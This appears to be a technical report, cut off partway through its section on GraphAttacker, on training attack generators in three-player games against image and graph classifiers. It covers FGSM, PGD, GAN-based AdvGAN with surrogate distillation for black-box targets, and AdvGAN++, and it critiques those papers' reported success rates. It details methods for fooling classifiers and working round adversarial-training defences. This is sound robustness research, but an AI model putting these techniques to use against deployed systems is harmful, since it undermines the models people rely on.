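# Three-player games for generating adversarial examples: attack generator, similarity discriminator and target-model feedback

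## Adversarial examples, generative adversarial networks and the third player

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, or built from scratch, so that a trained machine learning model, called the target model, gives a wrong answer. An attacker can look for adversarial examples one at a time or train a neural network, called an attack generator, to produce them in bulk. Since 2018, researchers have trained such generators in three-player games. The second player is a similarity discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated inputs from real ones and whose output pushes the generator towards realistic results. The third is the target model or a stand-in for it, which supplies target feedback, a signal of how well each attack worked.

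Researchers have built games of this kind against image classifiers, networks that analyse graphs, reinforcement-learning agents and language models. Their papers use the same terms for rather different set-ups. The most important difference is which players change during training.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a barely visible change that made the network misclassify it. Random noise was far less effective. Noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes with about a sixteenth of that spread reduced accuracy to zero.

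*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) provides the standard illustration. Goodfellow and his colleagues took a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly, and moved the pixel values up or down by 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon. Its confidence was 57.7% for "panda" before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

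Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across the input. If a model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and sums the results, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The total therefore grows with the number of pixels, even when the shift per pixel is tiny. With 150,000 values and $\epsilon = 0.007$, it is 1,050 times the average weight. They hypothesize that deep networks behave linearly enough for this to be the main cause. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, mentions another possible explanation, which is that models may rely on features of the data that do not line up with human perception.

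Given a classifier $f$, an input $x$ with true label $y$ and an altered input $x'$, an untargeted attack succeeds if $f$ gives $x'$ any wrong label, so $f(x') \neq y$. A targeted attack succeeds only if $f$ gives $x'$ the particular wrong label $t$ that the attacker chose, so $f(x') = t$. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the two success rates are not comparable.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack fools the target model within a stated limit. For images, the limit usually caps the size of the change. The $L_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any pixel value, and the $L_2$ norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole change. The limit matters as much as the rate. Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 89.4% of altered digits from MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digits, but they allowed a change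 of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than was needed for the panda image. They argue that this is acceptable because MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or blank, so people can still read the digits.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access knows the target model's parameters and can compute its gradients, while one with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. NIST divides black-box attacks into score-based ones, where the attacker receives the model's confidence scores, and decision-based ones, where the attacker receives only the final label. Grey-box access falls in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

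In practice, these settings differ in how the attacker obtains the gradient of the loss (a measure of how wrong the model is) with respect to the input. For each pixel, this gradient gives the direction in which a small change would increase the error. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient with one backward pass through the network, while one without that access can estimate it by sending many slightly different inputs and comparing the scores. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

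The attacker can instead train a surrogate model to imitate the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes the procedure. The attacker generates synthetic inputs, sends them to the target, records the labels it returns, and trains the surrogate on the resulting pairs. A heuristic picks further queries that help the surrogate approximate the target's decision boundaries. The attacker has full access to the surrogate's gradients, so they run a white-box attack on it and send the resulting adversarial examples to the target.

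This works only so far as attacks transfer, meaning that an example crafted against one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues found that transfer varied widely among six small MNIST models. Examples crafted on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused 20.3% errors on a similar network with layers of 100 units. In the opposite direction the error rate was 6.6%, and between two simple linear classifiers it reached 87.1%. Random noise larger than the adversarial changes caused no errors on the two hidden-layer networks, so transfer is real, but a given pair of models may show little of it. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) links transfer to changes that line up with a model's weights, and to model complexity.

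### Searching for each attack, or training a network to produce them

The oldest attacks search separately for each input. Szegedy and colleagues set the problem up as finding the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, and solved it approximately with a general-purpose optimiser, which is slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced this with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

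$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and the sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient for each pixel. Each pixel value with a nonzero gradient then moves by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. In the targeted version described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the attacker replaces $y$ with the chosen wrong label $t$ and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for $t$. The method's inventors designed it for speed, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that it is not meant to find the smallest possible change.

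Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi\Big(x_i + \eta \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_i, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\eta$, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls the image back inside the permitted limit whenever a step leaves it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this search by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does, though they grant that isolated ones may exist. If they are right, a trained generator working under the same size limit is unlikely to find much stronger attacks than PGD, so the reasons to use one would have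 to be speed, realism, or the ability to work without gradients.

A trained generator is fast because it takes an input and outputs the change to make in one forward pass, with no search. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that an optimisation-based search took more than three hours to produce 1,000 adversarial examples, FGSM took 0.06 seconds, and the paper's generator, AdvGAN, took under 0.01 seconds. The last figure leaves out the time spent training the generator, so the method is most useful to someone who needs a great many attacks. Once trained, the generator also no longer needs the target's gradients. Its drawback is that it uses the same weights for every input and makes one attempt at each, while a search can keep working on a difficult image.

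Search also gives the most widely used defence. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples, with their correct labels, so that it resists them. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner part searches for the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each input, and the outer part adjusts the model to perform well despite that change. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for the inner part and cut the error rate on FGSM attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD and reported accuracy above 89% on MNIST against the strongest attacks in their tests, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The same models kept accuracy above 95% on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10 against transferred attacks, which gives some idea of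 how much less effective attacks are when the attacker cannot see the target model. NIST notes that the defence takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Adversarial training is already a game between a target model and an attacker, but only the target model is a learner, meaning a player whose parameters change during the game. The attacker is a search procedure that has no parameters of its own and starts afresh on every image. The three-player systems put a learner on the attacking side, and many of them keep the target model's parameters fixed.

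### Generative adversarial networks

The similarity discriminator comes from a different line of work. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed the generative adversarial network (GAN) as a way to produce new data resembling a given collection, with no thought of fooling a classifier. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample. A discriminator $D$ receives either a real item or a generated one and outputs its estimate of the probability that the item is real. They compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both train on one quantity, which $D$ tries to make large and $G$ tries to make small:

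$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when $D$ gives real items a probability near 1, and the second is high when $D$ gives generated items a probability near 0. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs explains that a game with one such shared quantity is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses.

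For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$, where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated items. If an item is three times as common in the real data as in the generated data, the output is 3/4. When the two distributions are identical, the output is 1/2 everywhere and the generator cannot improve. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this is the only optimum, and that training reaches it if both players have unlimited capacity and the discriminator is optimal at every step. Actual neural networks do not meet these conditions, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the usual convergence guarantees then fail.

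Training alternates between $k$ updates to the discriminator with the generator held fixed and one update to the generator with the discriminator held fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues used $k = 1$. Early in training, the discriminator rejects poor samples with near certainty, so the second term flattens out and the generator receives almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommend training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. If the generator trains too long against an outdated discriminator, it can collapse, mapping many different noise inputs to the same output.

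"Adversarial training" sometimes also refers to GAN training. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, warn against confusing the two senses. In this report, the term always means the defence.

### The third player

A GAN by itself is no attack. A perfect generator produces data just like the real data, and the target model classifies such data as well as it classifies anything. To get adversarial examples the generator needs a further term in its objective. Xiao and colleagues' version has a form that fits many of the systems:

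$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{realism}} + \beta \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{size}}$$

Their generator takes a real input $x$ and outputs a change $G(x)$, so the adversarial example is $x + G(x)$. The attack loss is the target model's loss on that example, measured against the wrong label $t$ that the attacker wants. The realism loss is the GAN quantity above, with $x + G(x)$ in place of the generated sample. The size penalty is zero while the $L_2$ length of the change stays under a chosen bound $c$, and then grows with the excess. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the realism loss and the size penalty count relative to the attack loss.

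With only the attack loss, the generator could output anything that the target model labels $t$, including meaningless patterns or an ordinary picture of a $t$. With only the realism loss, it could leave the input unchanged, since an unaltered real input already looks real. Any change shorter than $c$, including no change, satisfies the size penalty, so that term alone gives the generator nothing to learn.

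Combining the attack loss with the size penalty gives roughly the problem that PGD solves, except that a network has to solve it for all inputs at once. Combining the attack loss with the realism loss allows large changes as long as the result looks like real data. A generator can then satisfy both terms by turning a convincing 3 into a convincing 8, but the target is right to answer "8" and has not been fooled. Xiao and colleagues guard against this by showing the discriminator only real items from the original class and by including the size penalty. The realism and attack terms can also pull the generator in different directions, which affects whether training converges.

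The attack term as written also assumes that the generator can receive a gradient through the target. If it cannot, the attacker can train on a surrogate or use reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses actions in an environment and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action from what it observes, to raise the total reward. An attack generator can be a policy that changes the input and receives a high reward when the target errs.

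All three terms of the objective depend on the generator's weights, so the generator is trained on all of them. Only the realism loss contains the discriminator's weights, so the discriminator is not trained on whether attacks succeed. The attack loss contains the target's weights, but AdvGAN's white-box form keeps them fixed. A frozen target supplies feedback without learning, so the game is mathematically still between two networks, with an extra fixed function in the generator's loss.

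"Three-player" can mean three learners, or two learners and a frozen target whose loss adds a term to the generator's objective. *GraphAttacker* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses "three-player game" for a design that allows both. The third network can train along with the other two, or the finished target model can take its place when the target's structure is unavailable. A frozen target has fixed weaknesses, so a generator that finds one can exploit it for the rest of training. If the target instead learns from the attacks, it can correct that weakness, so that the generator has to find another, and the target may become more robust.

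A surrogate model makes it harder to count the players. If the attacker keeps updating the surrogate during the game, it is a learner, but it is trained to copy the target, not to resist attacks. The generator benefits when the surrogate copies the target more accurately. A system can therefore have three learners, none of which is trained to defend against attacks.

The same four questions separate the systems from one another.

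| Question | Possible answers | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns? | Generator and discriminator only; also the target; also a surrogate | Shows whether any player adapts to resist the attacks |
| What counts as similar? | A trained discriminator's output; a bound on the size of the change; another fixed rule | Decides which outputs qualify as adversarial examples |
| What can the attacker read from the target? | Gradients; confidence scores; labels only; a reward | Sets how much access the attack requires |
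| In what order do updates run? | Which players stay fixed while another trains, and for how many steps | Affects whether one player outpaces the others |

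## AdvGAN: a frozen image classifier supplies the feedback

Xiao and colleagues published AdvGAN in 2018, and several later three-player systems start from its design. Baluja and Fischer had already trained a network to produce image attacks in 2017, without a discriminator, and Hu and Tan had used a GAN the same year to disguise malware. AdvGAN added a discriminator to image attacks, so realism no longer depended only on a fixed measure of the distance between two images.

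AdvGAN keeps the target model frozen in both its white-box and black-box forms. The white-box form trains only the generator and the discriminator, while the black-box form can train a surrogate model alongside them.

### The three losses

AdvGAN's objective combines the attack loss, the realism loss and the size penalty introduced above. Written out, with $\ell_f$ for the loss of the target model $f$, they are:

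$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}^f = \mathbb{E}_x \, \ell_f(x + G(x), t)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1 - D(x + G(x))\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0, \lVert G(x) \rVert_2 - c\big)$$

The GAN loss is the realism loss, and the hinge loss is the size penalty. If the bound $c$ is 3, a change of length 2.5 costs nothing and a change of length 3.4 costs 0.4. The generator minimises the weighted sum of all three, and the discriminator maximises it:

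$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}^f + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues replaced two of these formulas. For the GAN loss they used a least-squares version, which earlier work had found more stable. For the attack loss they used a formula that Carlini and Wagner had devised for their optimisation-based attack:

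$$\max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} f(x')_i - f(x')_t, \; 0\Big)$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image and $f(x')_i$ is the target's score for label $i$. Suppose the attacker wants the target to classify a 3 as an 8. If the target gives "3" a score of 9 and "8" a score of 4, the loss is 5. Once "8" has the highest score, the loss is 0 and only the other two losses influence how the image is altered. A successful example may therefore lie only just past the target's decision boundary, which leaves little margin if someone tests it on a different model.

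In addition to the hinge loss, Xiao and colleagues kept every attack within an $L_\infty$ cap of 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 8 on CIFAR-10, where they run from 0 to 255. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by the full 0.3 gives an $L_2$ length of 8.4, the maximum under the cap, so the hinge loss has an effect on MNIST only if $c$ is less than 8.4. The paper gives no values for $c$, $\alpha$ or $\beta$.

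### Training with white-box access

Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. In the generator's update, the gradient of the attack loss passes backwards through the target to the pixels of $x'$, and from there into the generator's weights $\theta_G$:

$$\nabla_{\theta_G} \, \ell_f(x', t) = \left(\frac{\partial G(x)}{\partial \theta_G}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{x'} \, \ell_f(x', t)$$

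The last factor is the pixel gradient that FGSM and PGD also use. Those methods apply it to a single image, whereas AdvGAN uses it to adjust the generator's weights, which are shared across all images. Because the target is frozen, only the discriminator adapts against the generator.

Xiao and colleagues call this setting "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs the target's parameters only while training the generator. Someone who briefly had a copy of the model could train a generator and keep attacking after losing the copy. But the generator would be out of date if the owner retrained the model.

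The paper does not discuss the extra training this speed can require. The generator receives the image but not the label $t$, so as the objective is written, an attacker who wants to choose among ten wrong labels has to train a generator for each.

### Black-box access and the surrogate as a third learner

An attacker with black-box access sees only the outputs $b(x)$ of the target model $b$, so Xiao and colleagues give the generator gradients from a surrogate instead. They call training the surrogate "distillation", after a technique for copying one network's behaviour into another, and compare a static and a dynamic version.

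In static distillation, the attacker collects images that were not in the target's training data, sends them to the target and trains the surrogate $f$ to reproduce the answers:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_x \, \mathcal{H}\big(f(x), b(x)\big)$$

The cross-entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is small when the two models give similar outputs. The attacker then freezes the surrogate and runs the white-box attack on it, without further feedback from the target.

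This can fail because the surrogate was trained to match the target only on ordinary images, while the generator is trained to produce unusual ones. Suppose the surrogate classifies a 3 with a faint stroke on its left side as an 8, but the target still classifies it as a 3. Distillation never exposes this disagreement because no ordinary image in the attacker's collection has such a stroke. The generator's loss falls whenever the surrogate outputs "8", so training can lead it to add that stroke to every 3. The attack then nearly always fools the surrogate but rarely fools the target.

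Dynamic distillation repeats two steps:

1. With the surrogate fixed, the attacker trains the generator and the discriminator against it, starting from their weights in the previous round.
2. With the generator fixed, the attacker sends its newest adversarial examples to the target, records the answers, and retrains the surrogate on these as well as on the original images.

In round $i$, the second step solves

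$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_x \, \mathcal{H}\big(f(x), b(x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_x \, \mathcal{H}\big(f(x + G_i(x)), b(x + G_i(x))\big)$$

In the example, the target classifies the digits with the extra stroke as "3", so the surrogate learns to do the same. The stroke then no longer lowers the generator's loss, and the generator has to find another change. If that change also fools the target, the surrogate learns the same wrong label in retraining, and the generator can keep using the change. Over many rounds, the changes that remain are mostly those that fool both models.

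The surrogate is a third learner. Retraining it works against the generator when an attack has fooled only the surrogate, but helps the generator when an attack has fooled the target. The surrogate does not learn the true label in either case, so dynamic distillation only makes it a more accurate copy of a vulnerable model.

| Player | White-box access | Static distillation | Dynamic distillation |
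|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Learns | Learns | Learns |
| Discriminator | Learns | Learns | Learns |
| Surrogate | Not used | Learns beforehand, then frozen | Learns in every round |
| Target model | Frozen, supplies gradients | Frozen, supplies outputs beforehand | Frozen, supplies outputs in every round |

In AdvGAN's black-box attack, the generator follows the gradients of a surrogate model to attack a different model, so its examples still have to transfer. Unlike in an ordinary transfer attack, the attacker checks in every round whether they do and corrects the surrogate where they do not. Xiao and colleagues' claim that the attack does not depend on transferability is therefore true only in a narrow sense.

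### Success rates on undefended models

Xiao and colleagues attacked three MNIST classifiers, called A, B and C, and two CIFAR-10 classifiers, a 32-layer ResNet and a larger Wide ResNet. All the attacks were targeted. These are the results in per cent:

| | MNIST A | MNIST B | MNIST C | CIFAR-10 ResNet | CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 92.4 | 95.0 |
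| Attack success, semi-whitebox | 97.9 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 94.7 | 99.3 |
| Attack success, dynamic distillation | 93.4 | 90.1 | 94.0 | 78.5 | 81.8 |
| Attack success, static distillation | 30.7 | 66.6 | 87.3 | 10.3 | 13.3 |

With dynamic distillation, the attack success rate is 4 to 7 percentage points lower on MNIST and 16 to 18 points lower on CIFAR-10 than when the attacker has access to the target's gradients. The paper's text gives the CIFAR-10 rate as above 80%, but that is true only for the Wide ResNet.

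The text also summarizes static distillation as 30% on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, the lowest rates in each group. On model C the static rate is 87.3%, less than 7 points below the dynamic one, probably because the surrogate has the same architecture as model C. A surrogate trained to copy a network of the same design is more likely to share its mistakes, and an attack on the surrogate then works on the target without further correction. Dynamic distillation helps most when the attacker has guessed the architecture wrongly, which is usual for someone who cannot see the target.

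The static rates on CIFAR-10 may be no better than the rate for unchanged images. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a generator that changed nothing would score about 10% if the test images included those already in class $t$. Xiao and colleagues do not say whether they excluded such images.

They also do not report how many queries either version used. Dynamic distillation sends new examples to the target in every round, so its surrogate trains on more of the target's outputs. Some of its advantage could come from having more data rather than from the choice of images. The paper has no control in which the surrogate gets the same number of additional outputs for randomly altered images, which would separate the two effects. Still, the blind-spot explanation fits the results well, since the gap is smallest where the surrogate's architecture matches the target's.

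### What the discriminator contributes

Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of each loss by training the generator on MNIST with parts of the objective removed, keeping the cap at 0.3. The attack success rate was 86.2% with the attack loss and a plain penalty on the $L_2$ length of the change, a setup similar to Baluja and Fischer's. Replacing the plain penalty with the hinge loss raised the rate to 91.1%. The full objective, including the discriminator, reached 98.3%.

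The first improvement occurs because a plain penalty always pulls the change towards zero, even when the change is already small, while the hinge loss applies no penalty to changes smaller than the bound $c$.

The second result is more surprising. The discriminator penalises altered images that look unreal, which gives the generator an extra requirement to meet. If each generator had found the best solution to its own objective, the one with fewer requirements should have fooled the target at least as often. The discriminator must therefore have affected how training went, or how well the generator's changes worked on new images. Xiao and colleagues suggest that success rates are high because the examples are closer to real data. The discriminator's gradient may also have helped the generator out of poor solutions, or the researchers may have chosen the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to suit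 the full objective and not adjusted them for the reduced ones. The paper reports one figure for each version, with no repeated runs, so chance may account for some of the gap.

More importantly, the comparison measures only how often the attacks succeed, while the discriminator is meant to make the altered images look real. Xiao and colleagues report no measure of realism for the versions without the discriminator. The $L_\infty$ cap applies to every version and already keeps each altered digit close to the original, so it is unclear how much the discriminator adds to the similarity. The ablation does support the claim that the full objective produced a stronger attack on MNIST.

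Xiao and colleagues did test realism in a separate study with human judges. They took 100 photographs from a 2017 attack competition and altered each one to make Inception v3, a standard image classifier, give a randomly chosen wrong label. They limited the change to 0.01 per pixel, and all 100 attacks succeeded. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then saw originals paired with their altered versions. Each pair appeared for two seconds, and the worker then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic image.

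The workers chose the altered image in 49.4% of 500 choices, where guessing would give about 50%. The paper reports a margin of 1.96 percentage points, but a 95% margin for 500 independent choices would be about 4.4 points, which gives a range of 45% to 54%. Even so, people clearly had great difficulty telling the altered images from the originals.

That result does not show that the discriminator was responsible. FGSM, which has no discriminator, changed the panda photograph by only slightly less than the 0.01 limit, and people cannot see that change either. The study could have shown whether the discriminator made a difference if the workers had also compared images from FGSM, or from a generator trained without the discriminator. No human study was done at the MNIST limit of 0.3, where the changes are large enough to see and Xiao and colleagues describe the digits as "somewhat highlighted".

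### Attacks on defended models

AdvGAN's success rates are much lower when the target has gone through adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues tested three kinds. The first used FGSM examples. The second, ensemble adversarial training, added FGSM examples made against two other networks, so that the model would learn to resist more than just attacks on itself. The third used the iterative PGD search of Mądry and colleagues. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

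| Target | No defence | FGSM training | Ensemble training | Iterative training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 97.9 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| MNIST B | 97.1 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| MNIST C | 98.3 | 18.7 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 94.7 | 16.0 | 14.3 | 29.5 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet | 99.3 | 14.3 | 13.9 | 20.8 |

Xiao and colleagues generated all of these examples against the undefended model and then tested them on the defended one. They describe this as a weaker threat model, in which the attacker does not know about the defence. The test therefore measures how well attacks transfer from a model to its defended version, not how a generator would do if it trained directly against the defended version.

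Under the same conditions, AdvGAN still had a higher attack success rate than both FGSM and Carlini and Wagner's optimisation-based attack in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and defence. The exception was model B with iterative training, where FGSM reached 9.0% and AdvGAN 6.6%. The margins were often small. On model A with the same defence, for example, AdvGAN reached 5.6% and FGSM 4.4%.

On CIFAR-10, iterative training appears to be the least protective of the three defenses, although it trains on the strongest attacks. One possible reason is that it lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so some of the attacks counted as successful may be mistakes the model would have made anyway. Xiao and colleagues do not report the defended models' accuracy on unaltered images, so readers cannot subtract those mistakes.

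In a similar test with black-box access, the attacker with less information surprisingly did better on MNIST. Against the defended versions of model B, examples from the black-box generator succeeded 10.3% to 12.2% of the time, compared with 5.8% to 7.2% for examples from the semi-whitebox generator. Perhaps the semi-whitebox generator relied on weaknesses specific to the undefended model B, and adversarial training removed them. The black-box generator had to find changes that worked on both a surrogate and the target, and such changes may transfer more easily to a third model. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, however, the semi-whitebox examples did slightly better.

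### The MNIST challenge

A public contest tested AdvGAN directly against a defended model. In *mnist challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited researchers to attack their network, which they had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 MNIST test images, and the score was the network's accuracy on them, so a lower score was better. The organisers released the architecture and the training code but kept the weights secret.

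The black-box entry from Xiao and colleagues took first place by reducing the network's accuracy to 92.76%. The runner-up, a PGD attack on three separately trained copies of the network, reduced it to 93.54%, a difference of 78 images. AdvGAN has kept first place since, mainly because the organisers closed the black-box contest on 15 October 2017, three weeks after the entry arrived. People other than the organisers entered only four of the attacks listed in the results table.

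Xiao and colleagues attacked a second robust network, using its publicly available weights. They report that AdvGAN reduced the network's accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 93.66% for PGD and 91.69% for the optimisation-based attack. Even when trained with the defended model's gradients, AdvGAN fooled it on only about one image in nine, compared with more than 97% success on the undefended MNIST models.

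Later results suggest that the lead over PGD came partly from a weak baseline. After the contest, Mądry and colleagues released the secret weights and kept a table of white-box attacks on that network until May 2022. A single run of PGD with 100 steps left 92.52% accuracy, but taking the best of 50 random restarts lowered this to 89.62%. The strongest attack in the table, the Guided Local Attack of August 2021, left 88.00%. AdvGAN's 88.93% comes from a different network, so it can't be compared exactly with these figures. If the two networks are about equally robust, as their shared training method suggests, AdvGAN was slightly better than PGD with 50 restarts and slightly worse than the best later attacks. This agrees with the conjecture that gradient-based attacks under a fixed limit cannot do much better than PGD.

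### AdvGAN++

*AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019) gives the generator features from the target model instead of the image's pixels, which AdvGAN used. These features are the output of the target's last convolutional layer, which represents the image more abstractly than pixels do. The generator combines them with a vector of random noise and produces the whole adversarial image, rather than a change to add to the original. This design builds on earlier evidence that these internal features are more vulnerable to adversarial changes than the image itself.

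The target model now supplies the generator's input as well as its feedback, but it remains frozen, so the generator and the discriminator are still the only networks that learn. The new input also removes the main benefit of the semi-whitebox setting. The attacker has to run each new image through the target's convolutional layers before attacking it, so they need a copy of those layers for as long as they keep attacking.

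Mangla and colleagues report success rates for AdvGAN++ of 98.4% on MNIST model C, 97.2% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet and 99.92% on the Wide ResNet, compared with 97.9%, 94.7% and 99.3% for AdvGAN. They conclude that features are a better starting point than pixels. The comparison does not establish this, because AdvGAN's attacks were targeted, while the AdvGAN++ generator only minimises the target model's confidence in the correct label. One would expect this easier, untargeted task alone to raise success rates by a few points. The MNIST figure given for AdvGAN is also its rate on model A. Its rate on model C was 98.3%, which reduces the gap to 0.1 points. Mangla and colleagues also replaced the hinge loss with a plain $L_2$ penalty and do not state what size limit they applied, so the two systems may have had different limits.

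On defended models the differences are larger. AdvGAN++ reached between 20% and 43%, again with examples made against the undefended model, and beat the AdvGAN figure in all nine comparisons. The baselines again appear to contain an error, because the AdvGAN figures for iterative and ensemble training are swapped relative to the original paper. Correcting the swap leaves AdvGAN++ ahead but changes the size of its lead. On the Wide ResNet with iterative training, for example, the baseline rises from 13.94% to 20.75%, against 43.2% for AdvGAN++.

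Mangla and colleagues also tested whether their examples transfer between undefended models. Examples made against the Wide ResNet fooled the ResNet 89.4% of the time, but examples made against the ResNet fooled the Wide ResNet 48.22% of the time. On MNIST, examples made against model C fooled model B 20.24% of the time. An attacker who relied on transfer alone would get very uneven results, as Xiao and colleagues did with static distillation.

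The AdvGAN figures in *AdvGAN++* match those in the original paper to the last digit, which suggests that Mangla and colleagues copied them instead of running AdvGAN again. The black-box figures for AdvGAN in *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (2021), which introduces the later system AI-GAN, also match to the last digit, which suggests the same. Neither paper therefore independently confirms AdvGAN's success rates. Anyone who wants to check them can start from an unofficial public implementation, listed on Ecosyste.ms as *Adversarial Attacks with AdvGAN and AdvRaLSGAN*, which covers MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the photographs from the 2017 competition.

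## GraphAttacker: the three-player game on graphs

AdvGAN can change a pixel by a very small amount, but a link in a graph either exists or does not. GraphAttacker adapts the three-player game to graphs. Chen and colleagues first posted it in January 2021 and published it in *IEEE Transactions on Network Science and Engineering* in 2022. Its players are a multi-strategy attack generator, a similarity discriminator and an attack discriminator. The attack discriminator supplies the target feedback, as the frozen classifier or the surrogate did in AdvGAN. In one version of the system it is also trained, but not to resist attacks or to copy the target model.

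### Graph neural networks and discrete links

Cora, one of the datasets that Chen and colleagues attack, is a graph whose 2,708 nodes are scientific papers and whose 5,427 links are citations. Each paper has 1,433 attributes, which record the words it contains. The adjacency matrix $A$ is a square table of zeros and ones that shows which pairs of nodes are linked. A second table, $X$, holds the attributes.

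A graph neural network classifies a node using the node's own attributes and those of the nodes around it. GraphAttacker relies on a common type, the graph convolutional network (GCN), in which each layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(\hat{A} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\big)$$

The first layer's input $H^{(0)}$ is the attribute table $X$. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ contains the trained weights, and $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with a link added from every node to itself, rescaled so that nodes with many links do not dominate. Each layer therefore mixes a node's numbers with those of its neighbours. After two layers, the predicted subject of a paper depends on papers up to two citations away, so an attacker can change the prediction by adding or removing citations, without touching the paper's text.

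Gradients are awkward to use on graphs because the attacker can only add or remove whole links. The gradient of the loss with respect to an entry of $A$ gives the effect of a tiny change to that entry, which may be quite different from the effect of adding or removing the link. Most existing graph attacks pick the best change with an optimiser built for one task. Chen and colleagues object that such optimisers do not carry over to other tasks, so they train a generator instead.

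### The generator

The generator has two parts. The feature extractor, a two-layer GCN, turns the graph into $Z$, a table with $d$ numbers for each node. The graph reconstructor then builds a new graph from $Z$:

$$\tilde{A}' = S\left(\frac{Z W_A + (Z W_A)^{\top}}{2}\right), \qquad \tilde{X}' = S(Z W_X)$$

$W_A$ and $W_X$ are weight matrices, and $S$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Averaging the matrix with its transpose gives the pair $(i, j)$ the same value as $(j, i)$. The result is a continuous graph, in which a link can have a fractional strength such as 0.3. To get an ordinary graph, Chen and colleagues set every entry above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0.

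This rounding blocks the gradient. Raising a strength from 0.30 to 0.31 does not change the rounded graph, so the derivative of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. Chen and colleagues therefore use the continuous graph for the attack feedback. But the attack discriminator's output can then depend on links that the rounding later removes. For example, thirty links with a strength of 0.45 might change the output, even though none would remain in the final graph.

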